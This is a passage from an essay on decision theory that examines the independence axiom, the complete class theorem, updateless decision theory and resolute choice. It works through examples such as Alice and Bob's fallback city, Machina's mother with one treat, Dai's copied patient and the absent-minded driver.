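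For each of the other three policies, we can find weights that justify it. Abraham Wald's *complete class theorem*, which Yudkowsky regarded as the real argument for expected utility, generalises this, with states of the world in place of the people in our table. Suppose there are finitely many states, each policy has a numerical score in each state, and the agent can also choose between policies at random. A policy is *undominated* if no other policy does at least as well in every state and better in some. For every undominated policy, we can then find non-negative weights, one for each state, such that no available policy has a higher weighted sum of scores. If we scale the weights to add up to 1, they look like probabilities, and the agent looks like an expected utility maximiser.

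The proof is geometric, and we can follow it for the case of two states:

1. Draw each policy as a point on a graph, with its score in one state as the horizontal coordinate and its score in the other as the vertical coordinate.
2. Add the points for random choices between policies. These fill in the area between the original points, so the available policies form a shape with no dents.
3. Pick an undominated policy. The region above and to the right of its point contains everything that would be better in both states, and none of the available policies lie there.
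4. Two regions that have no dents and don't overlap can be separated by a straight line. Draw such a line through the point.
5. The slope of the line gives the weights. All the available policies lie on the line or on the worse side of it, so none has a higher weighted sum than the chosen policy.

With more than two states, a flat surface takes the place of the line.

abramdemski (2018), in *Complete Class*, a post by the researcher Abram Demski, recommends the theorem as a foundation for decision theory. Money-pump arguments expose an agent's irrationality by exploiting it, whereas a complete class argument can expose the fault by helping the agent, since it identifies a policy that is better whatever happens. For an agent that decides once, this has a clear advantage. The argument involves no seller and no sequence of offers, and it doesn't matter what the agent would prefer after an observation.

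The parts of a single decision can be coherent or incoherent with one another, so Nesov's claim that there is nothing for the decision to be coherent with is too strong. An incoherent policy can do worse than another policy in every state. In Leong's dilemma, refusing to pay on both sides of the coin is such a policy, and no weighting of the states can justify it.

However, the theorem doesn't rule out refusing to pay Omega in counterfactual mugging. Refusing is undominated, because it leaves the agent $100 better off on tails. We can represent an agent that refuses as maximising expected utility if we give heads a weight below 1/101, as if the agent had been almost certain of tails before the toss. If it believed the coin was fair, these weights don't match its beliefs, but undominated choice by itself doesn't require them to.

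Some of the weights can also be zero. The original post claimed otherwise, but the commenter jessicata gave a counterexample. A forecaster states a probability that a coin will land heads, and the penalty is the square of the forecast's distance from the truth, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. Stating 0 is undominated, because no other forecast does as well if the coin lands tails. But only an agent that gives heads no weight would choose it. abramdemski accepted the correction, though he thought his original claim might still hold for agents with finitely many actions.

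The theorem also needs a numerical score for each policy in each state. Demski obtains these scores by applying von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem within each state, and jessicata pointed out that this already assumes preferences over lotteries. Demski replied that the step was temporary and that he dropped the assumption of probabilities later in the post. But using von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, even temporarily, requires independence within each state.

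An even more important criticism is that the theorem only lets us describe a choice after the agent has made it. In jessicata's words, it shows that we can rationalise an undominated choice as maximising a weighted sum, "not that it can be generated in this way". Her example is Nash's bargaining rule, which always picks an undominated result. Some weighted sum will therefore fit, but we learn which one only after applying the rule. She thinks this is also a criticism of Bayesianism, the view that an agent should have probabilities and maximise expected utility with them. abramdemski basically agreed, and wanted to know what alternative to Bayesian decision theory would correspond to Nash's rule.

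### Keeping the weights fixed

Alice and Bob's rule is of the same type as Nash's, and the weights that fit its choices differ from one list to another. Let a be Alice's weight and b be Bob's. If Atlanta and Boston are the only options, choosing Boston requires

0.3a + 0.6b > 0.6a + 0.2b, so a/b < 4/3

With an 80% chance of California, choosing Atlanta as the fallback requires

0.36a + 0.84b > 0.3a + 0.92b, so a/b > 4/3

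Each choice is undominated and fits some pair of weights, but no single pair fits both. If the ratio of the weights were exactly 4/3, the couple would be indifferent in both cases. Either choice would then be acceptable, but they would have no reason to pay a penny to change their fallback.

Independence also requires the weights to stay the same. An 80% chance of California multiplies the difference between the two fallbacks by 0.2 for both people. Alice's gain from Atlanta falls from 0.3 to 0.06, and Bob's loss falls from 0.4 to 0.08, so with fixed weights the couple must make the same choice as before. Under the product rule, the chance of California also raises Bob's expected utility, which makes each further gain for him count for less. His weight therefore falls relative to Alice's, and this reverses the couple's choice.

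The disagreement is therefore about what could require an agent to use the same weights on different lists. Dominance can't require this, because it compares policies on a single list. A money pump can't either if the agent keeps to its plan. The need for a fixed ranking also can't, because the product rule provides one. If the agent will face only one list, requiring the same weights on all of them concerns choices it will never make.

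One reason to keep weights fixed comes up in the comments on Fallenstein's post. A commenter observed that groups which cooperate by standard procedures often rank their options differently depending on what is available, and asked whether such groups can have a coherent direction. Someone suggested in reply that the members should bargain once, using the beliefs they started with, and then keep their bargaining powers fixed. The group would then maximise a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

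In the reply's example, one AI wants paperclips and another wants staples, and a coin toss decides which of them controls the universe. The winner finds that the universe has room for either 10¹⁰ of what it wants or 10²⁰ of what the other wants. Before the toss, each AI expects ½ × 10¹⁰ of what it wants if the winner will serve itself, and ½ × 10²⁰ if the winner will serve the other. The paperclip AI should therefore fill the universe with staples if it wins. The writer compares this to counterfactual mugging, and describes the proposal for fixed bargaining powers as an intuition without a careful justification.

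This proposal explains why the weights shouldn't change after the bargain, but not why the parties would have agreed on the same weights in other circumstances. If Alice and Bob start with an 80% chance of California, they can adopt weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and keep them forever. If they had started with no chance of California, they would have adopted different weights. Independence forbids this difference, but only one of the two bargains ever takes place.

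### Fallenstein's case for independence

Fallenstein argues that the genie's formula must satisfy independence as well as produce a ranking. In the example, Omega invites you to bet on a fair coin, and you have to decide how to bet. A correct bet on heads wins $10,000, a correct bet on tails wins $100, and a wrong bet earns $1. But there is a 3% chance that Omega has been called away, in which case it will cancel the game and probably send you a book as consolation.

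You would bet on heads if you knew that Omega was still there, and you wouldn't care how you had bet if you knew that it had left. The bet also has no effect on whether Omega leaves. So you should bet on heads, since it is better in one case and just as good in the other. Fallenstein's formal version requires that the chance of the other branch and what you get there both be the same whichever action you take, as they are in this example. These conditions exclude counterfactual mugging, so the argument needs only the restricted form of separability.

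Fallenstein supports the general principle by comparing it to a fact about evidence. Suppose you are 30% sure that someone is a witch, and you are about to run a test. If one result would make you more than 30% sure, the other must make you less than 30% sure. You can't expect to become more confident whatever the result, because then you should be more confident already. Fallenstein restates independence in the same form. If one result of an experiment would make an action seem more attractive, and the other would make it seem no less attractive, the action should seem more attractive already.

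We can use the couple to test whether this analogy brings updating back in. Suppose Alice and Bob are comparing Boston with Atlanta as their fallback and are about to hear whether Bob has the job. If he gets it, the fallback makes no difference. If he doesn't, a couple that updates would prefer Boston. So by Fallenstein's principle they should already prefer Boston, but they prefer Atlanta.

An updateless couple, however, doesn't come to prefer Boston when it hears that Bob has no offer, because it still ranks its policies exactly as it did before. Neither result makes Boston more attractive to the couple, so the couple satisfies the principle taken literally. It violates the principle only if we read "would seem more attractive" as "would be more attractive if California had never been possible". That reading assumes that the lost branch is irrelevant, which is the point in dispute.

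The mathematics shows where the analogy fails. For a hypothesis H and a test with result E or not-E,

P(H) = P(E) × P(H given E) + P(not-E) × P(H given not-E)

This follows from the rules of probability, even for an agent that never updates, because the conditional probabilities are ratios of probabilities it already has. The corresponding formula for value, which would make the value of a policy the average of its values on the two branches, doesn't follow from those rules. It is the kind of averaging that expected utility requires, so we can't assume it in an argument for expected utility.

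A defender could reply that the values on the two branches needn't come from updating. Before observing anything, the couple can tell us what it would choose if no offer were possible. That's true, so the analogy doesn't require the agent to update. But we would still need a reason why this answer should constrain a choice between plans in which an offer is possible.

*On The Independence Axiom* makes a different criticism of Fallenstein. It grants that independence is very nearly trivial for a genie that surveys all possible histories at once, and compares the genie to someone choosing a row from a spreadsheet, who will ignore an irrelevant column because they are looking at the whole row. It objects that a real agent lives in time and faces choices whose effects compound.

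This concedes too much. Only someone who looks at the whole row can let one column affect how much another matters. A genie that chooses a complete lookup table once, outside time, could score each table by multiplying Alice's and Bob's expected utilities, and its preferences would not satisfy independence. Garrabrant's suggestion that we give an updateless agent any complete ranking of lotteries describes such a genie. Deriving independence from a single choice among plans requires a further argument, whether or not the agent lives in time.

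Fallenstein imagines two AIs with the same preferences and beliefs. One has taken over the stock markets, and the other controls the world's nuclear weapons. If their preferences depend on whether the AI in question could blow up the Earth, they may want different things and come into conflict, even though their preferences are formally the same. Fallenstein concludes that a direction for steering the world should depend only on features of the world, and not on which agent is steering.

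We can adapt this into an objection to Alice and Bob's rule. Suppose two advisers follow it. One began with a 20% chance of an offer and the other with an 80% chance. Both now know that no offer came, and they agree on how much each person would like each city. Yet one recommends Boston and the other Atlanta. If they were maximising the same weighted sum, they would agree. It does seem odd for people with the same values to keep disagreeing once they know all the same facts about the options that are left.

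This is a better argument than the analogy with evidence, but an updateless agent has already accepted some of this oddness. Even expected utility maximisers can disagree in this way if they don't update. When Omega might have a rival, an agent that judges from before it opens the box refuses to pay, while one that judges from after opening it pays. Anyone who finds such disagreement intolerable has a reason to reject updatelessness as well as the couple's rule. It is still possible to tolerate the disagreement in Omega's case and reject it where the branches don't affect one another, but the difference needs explaining.

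Fallenstein also objects to caring about chances in themselves. In one example, a parent has an old car to give to one of two children and would rather toss a coin than pick a child. Fallenstein asks whether the parent would be just as happy to ask the children's crazy old kindergarten teacher which of them was better behaved, assuming that the parent considers either answer equally likely. If not, the parent cares about something other than the probabilities, and that belongs in the outcome. Fallenstein adds that no one can steer the world towards a 50% chance, because it isn't a property of the world, though the world can contain a parent who believes that each child has a 50% chance.

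This applies to Alice and Bob too, since they think an 80% chance of California benefits Bob even if he never gets there. But Bradley and Stefánsson hold that chances are objective features of a situation. If they are right, the couple can aim for a fair distribution of chances, and Fallenstein would have to count that distribution as part of the outcomes. If chances exist only in people's beliefs, the couple has to explain why Bob's lost chance should matter, and "we thought he might get the job" is a weaker claim on Alice's behalf than the original example suggests.

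### A temporary placeholder

The oddity that Garrabrant and Chen noticed has a partly historical explanation. In a 2026 comment on *On The Independence Axiom*, Wei Dai recalled that updateless decision theory grew partly out of his 2009 argument that uncertainty about one's own location in the world doesn't satisfy independence. Nesov replied that the point extends to more general kinds of uncertainty, and Dai wrote up the theory two months later. The theory still used expected utility for uncertainty about mathematics, which Dai asked readers to consider a temporary placeholder. He suggested that this history explains why the formulation is as weird as Garrabrant said. As far as Dai knew, the underlying problem was still open.

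The placeholder does less than expected utility does in most statements of the theory. Dai's original agent treats possible worlds as programs and has preferences over how a list of them turns out together, so it can care about combinations of branches, as Alice and Bob do. If it knew all of mathematics, it could work out what each policy leads to in every world and choose the combination it likes best, without averaging. A real agent can't run all the programs, so it is unsure what its policies lead to, and Dai had it average over that uncertainty.

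Garrabrant's proposal is thus closer to the original theory than the usual expected-utility summary is. In the comments on *Complete Class*, the user cousin_it describes a version that also does without probabilities over worlds. Each agent has only a utility function over *combined outcomes*, each of which specifies what happens in every possible world. If two such agents merge and the result is undominated, the merged agent must act as if it maximises a weighted sum of their utilities. According to cousin_it, the theory gives no information about what the weights should be.

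Dai's use of expected utility for mathematical uncertainty needs a separate defence, and Nesov's argument could apply here too. An agent that chooses once, before doing any calculations, has no second decision for its first to be consistent with. But the case for updating may be stronger for mathematics than for coins, because a coin that landed tails could have landed heads, whereas a calculation that comes out even could never have come out odd. If an agent should disregard possibilities that a calculation has ruled out, the usual derivation of independence may work for mathematical uncertainty even if it fails for coins. Expected utility would then be right for mathematical uncertainty, the only use of it that Dai called temporary.

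## The mother with one treat: coherence as keeping to a plan

Nesov thought every decision theory needs some principle of coherence, but he couldn't say what kind. One candidate is dynamic consistency without separability. It requires an agent to carry out the plan it judged best at the start, even if it would have chosen differently had it faced the later choice in isolation. This is a weaker requirement than expected utility, since Alice and Bob satisfy it by moving to Atlanta.

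In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, Machina (1989) defended this kind of agent with a story about a mother who has two children and one treat that she can't divide. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a fair coin than give it to either child outright. Like Alice and Bob, she prefers a lottery to any of its prizes, which no expected utility maximiser can do.

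She tosses the coin and one child wins. The other child then reminds her that she prefers tossing a coin to giving one of them the treat outright, and asks for a second toss.

The child's argument relies on separability, which here means that the mother should choose between handing over the treat and tossing again as if there had been no first toss. If she accepts this argument, whoever loses the second toss can repeat it, and nobody ever gets the treat.

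Machina's answer is that the losing child has already had a chance. Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* quotes him describing past risk as gone in the sense of "consumed (or 'borne')", not in the sense of irrelevant. His agent still takes that risk into account when comparing options after the toss. When the mother hands over the treat, she completes a plan that gave each child a one-half chance. Tossing again would give the loser a further one-quarter chance on top of the one-half chance of winning the first toss. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that the overall chances would then be three-quarters to one-quarter, which is unfair.

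This calculation assumes that the child who won the first toss would not have got a second one if they had lost. If the mother would toss again for either child, the chances stay equal and the second toss is pointless. But she would then have the same reason to toss a third time.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute mothers

Economists distinguish three ways to choose when a later choice may conflict with an earlier plan. A *naive* agent picks the plan that looks best now, without asking whether it will follow that plan later. A *sophisticated* agent predicts its later choices by backward induction and picks the best of the plans it would carry out. A *resolute* agent picks the best plan and carries it out, even when it would have chosen differently without the plan.

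We can see the difference if each toss knocks a crumb off the treat and there is time for at most two tosses. The mother would give up one crumb, but not two, for a fair chance. If she is naive or sophisticated, she also judges the second toss as if the first had never happened.

| Mother | Before the first toss | After one child wins | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Plans one toss | Gives up another crumb to toss again | A fair chance, two crumbs lost |
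| Sophisticated | Foresees that she would toss twice, so doesn't toss | Never gets this far | One child gets the whole treat outright |
| Resolute | Plans one toss | Gives the treat to the winner | A fair chance, one crumb lost |

Judged by the mother's initial ranking, the resolute mother gets the best result and the naive mother gets the worst. Lotito describes a 1976 example of Hammond's that has the same order. Someone would most like to take an addictive drug for a while and then stop, but after starting they won't want to stop. The naive agent becomes an addict, the sophisticated agent never starts, and the resolute agent starts and then stops. Like the sirens' song, the drug changes what its user wants, whereas the mother cares about fairness throughout.

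In his 1990 book, McClennen makes a practical case for resolute choice. The sophisticated mother could toss once and hand over the treat. She misses out on a fair toss only because she expects to go back on the result. A resolute agent avoids this problem by treating "evaluation at the initial decision point as dispositive of evaluation in the future". It does better by its own standards and doesn't need outside help, whereas the sophisticated mother would pay a neighbour a small fee to take the coin away after the first toss, although she could have stopped there for free.

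Ihor Kendiukhov, who wrote *On The Independence Axiom*, corrected his claim that sophisticated agents are immune to money pumps after Elliott Thornley objected to it. Kendiukhov still calls such agents dynamically consistent, because they never adopt a plan they will abandon. They aren't dynamically consistent by the definition used here, because the plan they carry out isn't the one they judged best.

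### When a past chance still matters

Bradley and Stefánsson, who think chances can be valuable in themselves, argue that the benefit of having had a chance remains however the coin lands. If the mother ignored the result of the toss, she would destroy that benefit. A mother who understands this can predict that, when the time comes, she will want to hand over the treat as the coin decided. She is sophisticated, because she plans around what she will later prefer, and she also sticks to her original plan. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz calls this *wise choice*.

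Their harder case has three people, who here become three children. The mother can give the whole treat to one particular child, or toss a coin between the other two, in which case the winner's treat is a crumb smaller. She prefers the toss because it spreads the chances more evenly. Once the coin has landed, however, she could still give the first child the whole treat without losing the crumb. A naive mother does that, which makes the toss pointless. A sophisticated mother who would judge afresh after the toss foresees this and gives the first child the treat without tossing. Bradley and Stefánsson's mother tosses, then gives the slightly smaller treat to the winner.

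This illustrates a general complaint in the comments on *On The Independence Axiom*. One commenter says that an agent which violates separability turns down an option that would satisfy its preferences better. If that is a fault in agents that fall for money pumps, the commenter finds it odd to excuse it here. The mother does turn down a crumb. But if the winner now has a claim to the treat, giving it to someone else isn't a better option, and she has lost nothing by refusing.

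The answer is less convincing when only the agent's own money is at stake. Lotito recounts a 1968 example in which Howard Raiffa presented Allais's original gambles as a draw from an urn with 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. The agent gets some fixed prize if the ball is orange, and if it is white, chooses between $1 million for certain and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. The agent announces at 8.55 what it will choose if the ball is white, draws at 9.00, and chooses at 9.05. Raiffa asked whether the choice should depend on the prize for an orange ball, and whether the answer at 8.55 should differ from the choice at 9.05.

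Independence requires answering no to both questions. Someone with Allais's preferences plans to take the certain million if an orange ball also pays $1 million, but to gamble if an orange ball pays nothing. A resolute agent follows its plan. So after drawing a white ball, its choice between the same two options depends on what an orange ball would have paid.

Machina's view allows this, but it is unclear what lasting difference the orange balls made. The losing child had a chance that a fair-minded mother can point to, while the agent with the white ball has only been spared a risk. The risk may have been frightening, but it lasted five minutes, and many people with Allais's preferences don't seem to be thinking of fear. Similarly, Bradley and Stefánsson defend resoluteness about fair chances but don't extend the defence to people who simply dislike unknown odds, because they see no lasting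 benefit in that case.

### Gustafsson's dilemma

In a 2026 comment on *On The Independence Axiom*, Thornley summarised Gustafsson's argument against resolute choice as a dilemma. When a resolute agent follows a plan it would otherwise have abandoned, it either acts against its present preferences or has changed them. Acting against them seems irrational, and changing them doesn't defend the preferences it started with.

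*Money-Pump Arguments* develops both sides. Gustafsson defines outcomes to include everything the agent cares about, so if the mother prefers another toss, all things considered, handing over the treat achieves nothing she wants. McClennen's defenders can say that adopting the plan got her something better than she would otherwise have had. Gustafsson replies that this was a reason to adopt the plan but isn't a reason to keep to it now, because she can no longer choose never to have adopted it. Her alternative now is a second toss, which she prefers.

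Suppose instead that adopting the plan changes her preferences, so that she no longer wants a second toss. She avoids the pump, but Gustafsson counts this as a success for the money-pump argument, because she had to give up the preferences that exposed her to it. He adds that changing one's preferences is an extra option that belongs in the decision tree. A seller can attach a cost to that option, and if the cost is high enough, the agent will face the original pump.

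Kendiukhov replied that a resolute agent need not act against its preferences or change them. Its preference was always over the whole course of events, and at every point it prefers to continue the same course. It appears to violate or change its preferences only if we assume that its real preference at each point is the one it would have had if the problem had started there.

This reply fits Machina's agent better than McClennen's, although Lotito treats the two as substantially the same because they make the same choices. Machina's agent counts past risks when it compares its options, so it prefers what it chooses. McClennen's agent, as Lotito describes it, carries out its plan even when it prefers another option, which is the first side of the dilemma.

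*On Money-Pump Arguments*, a critique of Gustafsson's book, supports Kendiukhov in two ways. It notes that Gustafsson's case against resolute choice itself relies on separability. It also suggests that someone who pays to travel from city to city and back might value the route as well as where they end up, in which case they got what they paid for.

Gustafsson anticipates part of this. He considers an agent whose outcomes include whether it kept to its plan, and asks why it should care about that. Its reasons for making the plan may no longer apply, and he thinks having made the plan isn't itself a reason to follow it. He is challenging the agent to say what in the past matters to it, rather than simply assuming separability.

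I think the mother can meet the challenge but many resolute agents can't. She refuses a second toss because the losing child has had a fair chance, and that reason would be just as good if the children's father had tossed the coin while she was out of the room. So her refusal doesn't need her plan to make it reasonable. An agent that takes Raiffa's gamble only because it said at 8.55 that it would has no comparable reason.

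Kendiukhov can still say that the agent's preferences never conflicted. The mother's preference for tossing over simply giving the treat away concerns a different problem, in which nothing has happened yet, as does Alice and Bob's preference for Boston. This reply shows that a resolute agent can have consistent preferences, but not that those preferences are reasonable, which was Gustafsson's other question.

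### Is a long-term bettor resolute?

Kendiukhov cites *ergodicity economics*, a research programme led by the physicist Ole Peters, as an example of resolute choice. Its proponents judge a gamble by how fast one person's wealth would grow if that person kept playing, rather than by the average result across many people who each play once.

The two can differ greatly. One commenter mentions a repeated bet with even chances of gaining 50% or losing 40% of one's wealth. Each round adds 5% to the gambler's wealth on average, but one win and one loss together multiply it by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. After 100 rounds, a gambler with 50 wins and 50 losses has about 0.5% of what they started with. The average across all gamblers is more than 130 times the starting amount, because a few of them become extremely rich.

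Staking only part of one's wealth works better. If the gambler stakes a quarter of it each time, a win adds 12.5% and a loss takes away 10%, so a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 1.0125. After 50 wins and 50 losses, the gambler has about 1.86 times the starting amount. For this bet, a quarter is the stake that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. The rule for finding such stakes is called the *Kelly criterion*.

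Kendiukhov argues that an agent which maximises long-run growth violates independence. It acts as if its utility were the logarithm of its wealth when bets multiply that wealth, and as if its utility were the wealth itself when bets add or subtract fixed sums. So its preference between two gambles can depend on what they are mixed with. He says nobody can money-pump the agent, because it settles on a strategy for the whole process and follows it.

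A commenter objected that an ordinary expected utility maximiser with logarithmic utility would also stake a quarter. When the sums are small compared with its wealth, it also comes close to maximising its average winnings. With $1,000, for example, it accepts an even chance of winning $6 or losing $5. Its policy changes with the kind of bet, but its preferences stay the same and satisfy independence.

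Kendiukhov answered that the two agents differ when bets add or subtract fixed sums, because his agent ignores risk completely and the one with logarithmic utility doesn't. They do differ when the sums are large. Suppose an agent with $1,000 can repeatedly take an even chance of winning $600 or losing $500. The average gain is $50, so Kendiukhov's agent accepts. The agent with logarithmic utility refuses, because a win would multiply its wealth by 1.6 and a loss by 0.5, and 1.6 × 0.5 is less than 1. The commenter thinks refusing is better for long-run growth, since large losses risk ruin. Here, an agent that accepts has a one in four chance of losing all its money in the first two rounds.

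So in the cases that make ergodicity economics attractive, expected utility recommends the same choices. In the fixed-sum case, where the two recommend different choices, the ergodic rule looks worse. Kendiukhov also pointed to stranger kinds of growth, for which he says the rule matches neither logarithmic nor linear utility. The commenter thought that maximising long-run growth would still mean maximising expected final log wealth.

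Another commenter noted that an agent isn't a counterexample just because it follows a strategy, since agents that satisfy independence also keep to their plans. To support Kendiukhov's claim, we need an agent that keeps to its plan even though it would change the plan if it evaluated its options afresh. Machina's mother is such an agent, but the gambler who stakes a quarter isn't, because an agent with logarithmic utility that starts afresh after every round will stake a quarter again.

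### What an agent has to remember

Another reply to money pumps is that they assume the agent has no memory. *Money-Pump Arguments* opens with a professor who prefers contract A to B, B to C and C to A. A dean lets him trade A for C, C for B and B for A, charging $20 each time. The professor ends up back with A, having lost $60. If he remembered that he had A before he paid anything, he could refuse the last trade.

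Separability requires the professor to choose as he would if he had forgotten. Gustafsson defends this by treating the lost opportunity as a sunk cost. By the last trade, the professor can no longer have A for free, so he has no reason to turn down a contract he prefers at the price.

Remembering past payments also protects an agent less than it seems to. In the version of Yudkowsky's switch that starts at B, an agent pays a penny for a lock because it expects to accept a free move to A after tails. Suppose the agent uses its memory only to avoid paying for something it once had for free. If it declines the lock, it will have paid nothing by the time the coin lands, so its rule will give it no reason to refuse the free move. It can foresee this, so it buys the lock and pays for something it could have kept for free.

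Its rule might also require it to refuse the lock, since buying the lock completes the pump. Gustafsson considers this response for an agent with the professor's preferences and replies that such an agent already knows it won't end up with the free option, so it has no reason to turn down the best result it can still expect. To keep that option, the agent must count on its later choices. It has to remember that it meant to stay at B, or that heads had been possible, and let this affect what it does after tails. Memory therefore helps only an agent already willing to violate separability.

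### A constraint on carrying out plans

The naive mother violates dynamic consistency when she tosses a second time, and so does Yudkowsky's agent when it pays its second penny. But dynamic consistency doesn't tell an agent which plan to adopt. A professor could plan to give the dean $60 and end up with the contract he already has, then do exactly that. Alice and Bob could plan to accept both of the trades that leave each of them worse off. A resolute agent can pay Omega or refuse, provided it does what it planned.

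It is also hard to tell from an agent's behavior whether it has kept to a plan. Lotito notes that Hammond used another notion of consistency in 1982, under which every series of choices is consistent because any series carries out some plan. The naive mother tosses twice, just as a mother who planned two tosses would, so we can call her inconsistent only if we know what she planned before the first toss. Some agents may follow plans they never made, as Garrabrant suggests Alice and Bob could do if the employer withdrew the offer overnight. Someone would have to reconstruct a plan for them before we could call them inconsistent.

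One commenter on *On The Independence Axiom* is open to violating independence but dislikes resolute choice, because it adds a special time at which the agent fixes its strategy. Adding such a time works in toy problems, where the world begins with the game. In other problems, the best plan can depend on when the agent fixes its strategy, as with Bob's chances before and after his interview, and the agent can keep perfectly to whichever plan results.

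The principle therefore gives Nesov little of what he was looking for. He wanted to know how decisions in different situations should fit together, but dynamic consistency only requires an agent to act consistently with a decision it has already made. An updateless agent does this almost automatically, whatever policy it chooses.

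## The forgetful driver and the copied patient: coherence across places

A single policy can govern several acts by an agent that can't tell which of them it is performing. Judging each act on its own can then give a different answer from the policy, even though the agent never abandons a plan or changes its mind.

### Two patients and three buttons

In 2009, Wei Dai imagined a patient who is copied while asleep. The original and the clone wake up in identical rooms, each with three buttons. Button A gives vaccine A to whoever presses it, and button B gives vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the clone. The patient wants at least one of the two to get a vaccine that works, and so presses C.

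Dai used the case to discuss *indexical uncertainty*, or uncertainty about where or when you are in the world. We can add numbers by supposing that exactly one vaccine works and that there is a 60% chance it is A. The two patients reason alike, so they press the same button. Pressing A succeeds 60% of the time, pressing B succeeds 40% of the time, and pressing C always succeeds.

Suppose the patient treats "I am the original" like the result of a fair coin toss. Button C then looks like an even chance of getting vaccine A or vaccine B. Vaccine A is more likely to work, so by independence the patient should prefer to replace the half chance of B with a half chance of A. That amounts to pressing button A, which is worse than pressing C.

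*indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* argues that the usual justification for the axiom fails here. What happens in one possible world shouldn't affect what you prefer in another, because only one of them is actual, but both rooms are actual. If the other patient gets A, it is better for this one to get B, and vice versa, so "I get vaccine A" has no utility of its own. If each outcome instead describes what happens to both patients, pressing C has the same outcome in either room, and the probability of being the original doesn't affect the decision. We also can't mix two such outcomes according to which room the patient is in, because that would put two complete descriptions in the same world.

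The patient can still maximise expected utility. The probabilities that each vaccine works are ordinary, and an agent that compares complete outcomes will press C. One critic of the post said that if an agent's possible states seem to interact, the agent has represented them incorrectly, and the standard model isn't at fault. That is a good answer here, but it requires judging both rooms together.

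Nesov replied that the problem arises for any kind of uncertainty, because "possible worlds can trade with each other". Two places in one world can exchange information physically, but two possible worlds can do so only through minds that can work out what minds in the other world would do. Nesov therefore regarded independence as an approximation that will break down as agents get better at this kind of reasoning.

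Dai asked what kind of decision theory could handle such cases. Nesov answered that an agent should compare whole strategies, "so that there is only one global decision", with each act a component of the best strategy. An agent that doesn't know where it is must choose a strategy with the same act in all the places it can't tell apart. This view underlies his 2022 argument that a single decision has nothing to be coherent with.

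Dai also asked what probabilities would be for. He concluded from Nesov's answers that they help determine bargaining power, so a possible agent counts for more in the compromise if it was more likely to exist. But he still wanted a rule for reaching the compromise, and he noted that the resulting preferences might not maximise expected utility.

Dai later recalled that updateless decision theory grew partly out of this exchange. A 2012 list of problems that motivated the theory links to the vaccine post. In Nesov's answer, the agent already chose a whole strategy at once, which it did not do in Dai's first version of the theory.

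The vaccine case doesn't establish Nesov's more general claim. The patient cares about the other room because someone is in it, so a critic can accept everything about the vaccines and still think that, in counterfactual mugging, the other outcome stops mattering once the coin has landed.

### A driver who can't count junctions

The vaccine case has a button that makes identical patients do different things. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, described an agent who has no such button. A man in a bar is planning his drive home. Leaving the highway at the first junction takes him to a disastrous area (payoff 0), leaving at the second takes him home (payoff 4), and passing both takes him to a motel for the night (payoff 1). The junctions look the same, and he knows that at either one he won't remember whether he has already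 passed the other.

If he always exits he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1. He does better by leaving it to chance at each junction. If he continues with probability p each time, his expected payoff is

V(p) = p² + 4p(1 − p) = 4p − 3p²

This is highest when p is 2/3, where it is 4/3.

Like the driver, Alice and Bob prefer a gamble to any fixed choice, but the driver's reason is compatible with independence. If he tossed one coin in the bar to decide between always exiting and always continuing, his expected payoff would be between 0 and 1. Randomising separately at each junction gives him a chance of getting home, which neither fixed plan does.

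When he reaches a junction, he may reconsider. Under his plan, he always reaches the first junction and reaches the second on two trips out of three. So three out of every five junctions he reaches are first junctions, and he believes with probability 0.6 that he is at the first. Suppose he now chooses a new p for this junction and any later one. His expected payoff is

0.6 × [p² + 4p(1 − p)] + 0.4 × [p + 4(1 − p)] = 1.6 + 1.2p − 1.8p²

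His expected payoff is highest when p is 1/3, and he thinks the change will raise it from 1.6 to 1.8. But if he always drove this way, he would average only 1, less than the 4/3 he planned for.

Piccione and Rubinstein call this a paradox because nothing has happened to justify a change of plan. The driver still wants the same things, and he knew in the bar that he would reach a junction.

He could notice that his belief of 0.6 depended on the old plan. If he continues with probability 1/3, he should be 75% sure that he is at the first junction, and with that belief he would rather continue with probability 1/2. He stops revising only when his probability of continuing is 4/9, because his belief then fits his plan and he has no wish to change it. Piccione and Rubinstein call such a strategy *time consistent*. This is the only time-consistent strategy, but it is worth about 1.19, less than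 the best plan.

### Holding the other junction fixed

In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) agreed that the driver has different things to consider in the bar and on the road, but denied any inconsistency. They argued that a driver at one intersection can decide what to do "only there, and not at the other intersection" (quoted in Piccione and Rubinstein's reply to their critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, 1997).

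So the driver should assume that he continues with probability 2/3 at the other junction, whatever he does at this one. If this is the first junction and he continues, he expects ⅓ × 4 + ⅔ × 1 = 2. His options are then worth:

Exit: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6

Continue: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6

He is indifferent, so he has no reason to depart from the plan.

The tie isn't a coincidence. If he continues with probability p at the other junction, and forms his beliefs accordingly, continuing here is better than exiting by

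(4 − 6p) / (1 + p)

The numerator is the slope of V, the rate at which the plan improves as p rises. The denominator is the average number of junctions he reaches per trip. Changing p slightly changes what he does at both junctions, and for a small change the two effects add. The comparison at a single junction therefore shows whether a slightly higher p would improve the plan. At the best plan the slope is zero, so the two acts tie.

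Piccione and Rubinstein prove that a best plan always passes this kind of test, but they don't think everyone has to use it. They ask why the driver should treat a change of mind as a one-off when he would face identical circumstances at the next junction. They also think the paradox is strongest when he can't randomise. If he plans always to continue, exiting looks better, by 2 to 1. If he plans always to exit, he must be at the first junction, so he would rather continue now and exit at the next. That would get him home, but no plan can do that without randomising.

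The tie also gives him no reason to continue with probability 2/3. By his calculation at the junction, exiting for certain would be just as good. He has to get the 2/3 by remembering his plan or by working it out again.

An updateless driver does the latter. In Dai's 2009 LessWrong post, also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, the agent computes the average payoff of each way of driving and exits a third of the time. Dai asked why the economists didn't recommend this, but admitted in the discussion that the method never uses the probability of being at the first junction, which made it unsatisfying as an account of what the driver should believe.

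### Which beliefs go with which theory

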